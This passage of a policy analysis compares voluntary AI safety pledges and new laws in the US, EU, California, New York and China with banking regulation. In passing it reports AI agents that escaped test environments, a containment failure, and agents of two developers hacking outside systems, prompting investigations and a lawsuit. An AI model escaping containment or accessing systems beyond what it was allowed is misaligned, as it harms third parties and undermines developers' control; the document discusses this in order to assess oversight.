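Banks have long had similar layers of oversight. RBS had risk managers, outside auditors and a board. It also had a supervisor with legal powers, which the Accord does not provide. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that day that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, although the agreement relies on outside auditors.

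Dario Amodei of Anthropic and David Sacks, Trump's adviser, disagreed about what the Accord had achieved. Amodei, who wanted frontier development to slow down, stressed that it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes him as treating the job as done. The Accord's wording allows both views, since it mentions possible future laws without proposing any. Mark Zuckerberg, who had lobbied against the voluntary government review in May, also called the Accord a start, so the phrase does not commit anyone to much.

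#### What the companies would have to add

According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the six companies had already adopted several of the practices. On paper this is truer of some than of others. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of the criteria are close to the Accord's second, third and fourth layers:

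| Company | Internal audit | Outside audit or review | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has written down. But if they are a fair guide to what companies do, Google, Meta and xAI would have to do a good deal more to comply with the Accord, and even Anthropic and OpenAI would have to do some new things.

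How strict the Accord is in practice depends on the auditors. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who may audit a company, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. (Desai's company sells AI audits and would gain from an accreditation requirement, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.) Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might give its auditor full access, while the other hires the firm that designed its controls and asks it to check only a few of them. The companies also choose and pay their auditors. The OCC and the OTS similarly depended on fees from the banks they oversaw, but unlike the auditors, they had the power to punish the companies that paid them.

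The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Trump had announced the task force in October, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

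The companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards to audit, and they have no deadline for finishing the audits. The promise about boards is weaker, because each company only "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

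It is too early to say whether the Accord has changed what companies do. OpenAI's second pause in training, the costliest recent step by any signer, began nine days before the signing and followed a containment failure. Because the Accord lets each company choose its own speed, Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

### What became of the Seoul commitments

The promises companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 have had longer to show results. Sixteen companies accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The group included Chinese companies, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, so it was much broader than the one at the White House.

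Each company promised to decide at what point a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds, which is a stronger promise than any in the later agreements.

The deadline seems to have prompted companies to produce frameworks. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced them, more than half in 2025. Some would probably have done so anyway, since *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first frameworks to September 2023.

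The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen signers had missed at least part of the promise by the deadline, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. Eight of the twenty signers had still not published a framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signers (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

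The frameworks that did appear are mostly vague. Stelling and colleagues scored them between 8% and 34% overall, with a median of 18%. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for commitments to look for dangers not yet identified. The benchmark is demanding for such a young industry, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies could therefore promise far more by adopting practices their peers already use. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that it is often unclear to outsiders whether companies keep the promises they have made.

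Some commitments also became weaker. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped its commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several other places. Other frameworks measure a company's risk relative to its competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

The Seoul commitments allow a company to change its approach if it publishes its reasons. xAI gave no clear justification for its changes. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its unilateral promise to pause, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of openness. But a promise to stop was the core of the Seoul commitments, and by mid-2026 the four leading American signers had all weakened theirs.

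So a voluntary agreement got companies to publish but did not hold them to stopping, which is harder. An earlier set of voluntary promises had a similar result. Companies did the most to mark AI-generated content and the least to secure their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report*. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards.

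### The Paris Call and its missing signers

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

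A common minimum standard removes the advantage of weaker safety practices only if a company's direct rivals accept it too. OpenAI competes with Google for the same customers, so if outside testing delays an OpenAI model, a rival that hasn't promised such testing benefits. OpenAI promised this testing only "where appropriate", which lets it skip the testing if the delays would hurt its business.

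The promise to share alerts may do more good, because it can work without every rival taking part. If a company learns how another's agents got out of a test environment, it can repair its own test environment before its agents get out the same way. The company that sends the alert admits a failure but reveals little that would help anyone build a better model.

### The EU's new powers

EU law gives regulators stronger powers than any other law written for frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

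A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a voluntary code, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. This fixes one weakness of the Seoul commitments, under which companies decided what to publish and no official checked it against a standard.

The maximum fine, 3 per cent of a year's turnover, is about 11 days' revenue. A company that gained 15 days' revenue by skipping some of its testing and launching a month early would come out ahead even if the Commission always imposed the full fine. If the Commission caught only half of such cases, the expected fine would fall to five or six days' revenue. In the race between two firms described earlier, a penalty smaller than the gain from speed did not change what the firms did. Losing European customers for months would cost much more, so the power to restrict sales is probably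 the better deterrent, if companies believe the Commission would use it.

The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month into Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had hacked outside systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they tested and contained their models.

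Some lawyers argue that such tests fall under a research exemption, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the strictest AI law in force does not cover the testing during which the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

So far, the new laws have most clearly changed the documents companies write, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. There is little evidence yet that the AI Act has led any company to test a model for longer or hold one back from release.

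### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes part of the Seoul promise a legal duty. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that also covers models they use internally. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. It takes effect in January 2027.

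The penalties are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes.

A deeper problem with SB 53 is that it holds each company to a framework the company wrote itself, whereas Basel I, for all its faults, set the same 8% capital minimum for every bank it covered. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. A company whose framework says it "may" bring in outside testers does not violate anything by leaving them out, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to make the framework vaguer.

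Still, the California and New York laws are evidence against a simple race to the bottom. California had the most to lose if strict rules drove developers away, because most of the leading American ones have their headquarters there, yet it legislated first. Hochul signed New York's law in the same month as Trump's order against state AI laws. Both laws are fairly mild, which may have made them easier to enact.

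#### The threat of lawsuits

Lawsuits could cost companies more than the fines. Duball reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm have filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. They argue that OpenAI broke a California law on computer access and cannot defend itself by saying its agents acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

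A company that must pay for the harm it causes has less reason to ignore the risks it imposes on others, even without a common standard. But liability works only if someone is able to sue afterward and the company is able to pay, so it suits a break-in at a software company much better than a catastrophe.

### The bills in Congress

According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published a proposal in June 2026 to write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach the company called "reverse federalism". The proposal came out alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The White House, by contrast, wanted to block state laws.

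Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Three parts of it stood out:

- Companies could use evaluators who had no licence, which would leave open the question Desai raised about the Accord's auditors.
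- The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- The bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The rule on blocking models would matter most. Bank supervisors can ask for more capital years before a bank is in danger, without proving that it is about to fail. AI regulators will rarely have proof of an imminent catastrophe in time to act. But Anthropic had a good reason to want a judge involved after it was forced to withdraw its models in June. A law could address both problems by letting regulators delay a model on weaker evidence and giving the company a quick appeal.

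None of these bills had become law by early December. Trump still opposed federal legislation, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that this made a strong AI law much more likely, but noted that it would still need Trump's signature.

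### What the United States and China say they agreed

A federal law would not bind Chinese developers, except perhaps when they sell in the United States, and competition with China is the reason American officials most often give for avoiding strict rules. But after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

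Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of the meeting differ. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but did not specify them. The Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

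These statements set no minimum requirements and contain nothing that can be checked. The incident channel is more promising, because each side can use it without trusting the other's promises. Banking cooperation also began modestly, and the Basel Committee took 14 years to agree on its first minimum capital requirement. AI companies now release several major models a year, so a similar delay would do far more harm.

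### Is coordination harder than in banking?

In his 2026 working paper for the OECD, *Regulatory Governance of the Digital Economy*, Paech argues that financial supervisors after 2008 could at least agree on stability as their goal, while digital regulators have no shared goal. Their governments disagree about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and technical work will not settle those disagreements. He recommends binding agreements where interests align and tolerance of differences elsewhere. He also recommends that countries attach conditions to market access, so that they keep some leverage over companies they cannot otherwise reach.

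His argument is about the whole digital economy, including online platforms. Catastrophic risk from frontier models is a narrower subject and looks more like financial stability. Governments that disagree about free speech can still agree that a model should not escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon. Banking regulators did not always share a goal either. Japan, for example, joined the Basel negotiations under pressure.

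A better reason for pessimism is that governments also want powerful AI for themselves. A country that acts alone to slow its AI companies may fear losing a military advantage, which is much harder to give up than the lending business it might lose by raising its banks' capital requirements alone. The models that most need common limits, such as those best at hacking, are also the ones armies and intelligence agencies most want.

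Three features of the industry could make up for some of this.

An American agreement is easy to arrange because there are few frontier companies, and the leaders of most of them sat at one White House table in September. Bank supervisors also found it easier to agree on Basel I because there were few of them. But Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the Accord, nor has any Chinese company. The number of serious competitors could also grow as more companies release strong models that anyone can download.

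Frontier AI companies depend on advanced chips that few firms can supply. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for such chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. None of the safety agreements or laws has slowed a company that much.

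The United States, however, is using its control of chips to stay ahead, not to raise anyone's safety standards. In 1987 foreign banks could expect to keep doing business in New York and London if their governments accepted the common rules. Moonshot, by contrast, cannot regain its computing power by publishing a safety framework or accepting an audit, so it has a reason to look for other chips but no new reason to be careful.

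**Large markets.** The AI Act already makes access to European customers conditional on meeting its requirements, much as Paech recommends. This works for models sold as an online service, because the Commission can order the company to stop selling them. It works less well for open models, the strongest of which are Chinese, because a company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

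The United States and the EU together could put far more pressure on AI developers than either could alone, as the United States and Britain did with banks in 1987. But the American government has pressed its allies to regulate AI less, and it has not offered to make access to its market conditional on a safety standard shared with Europe.
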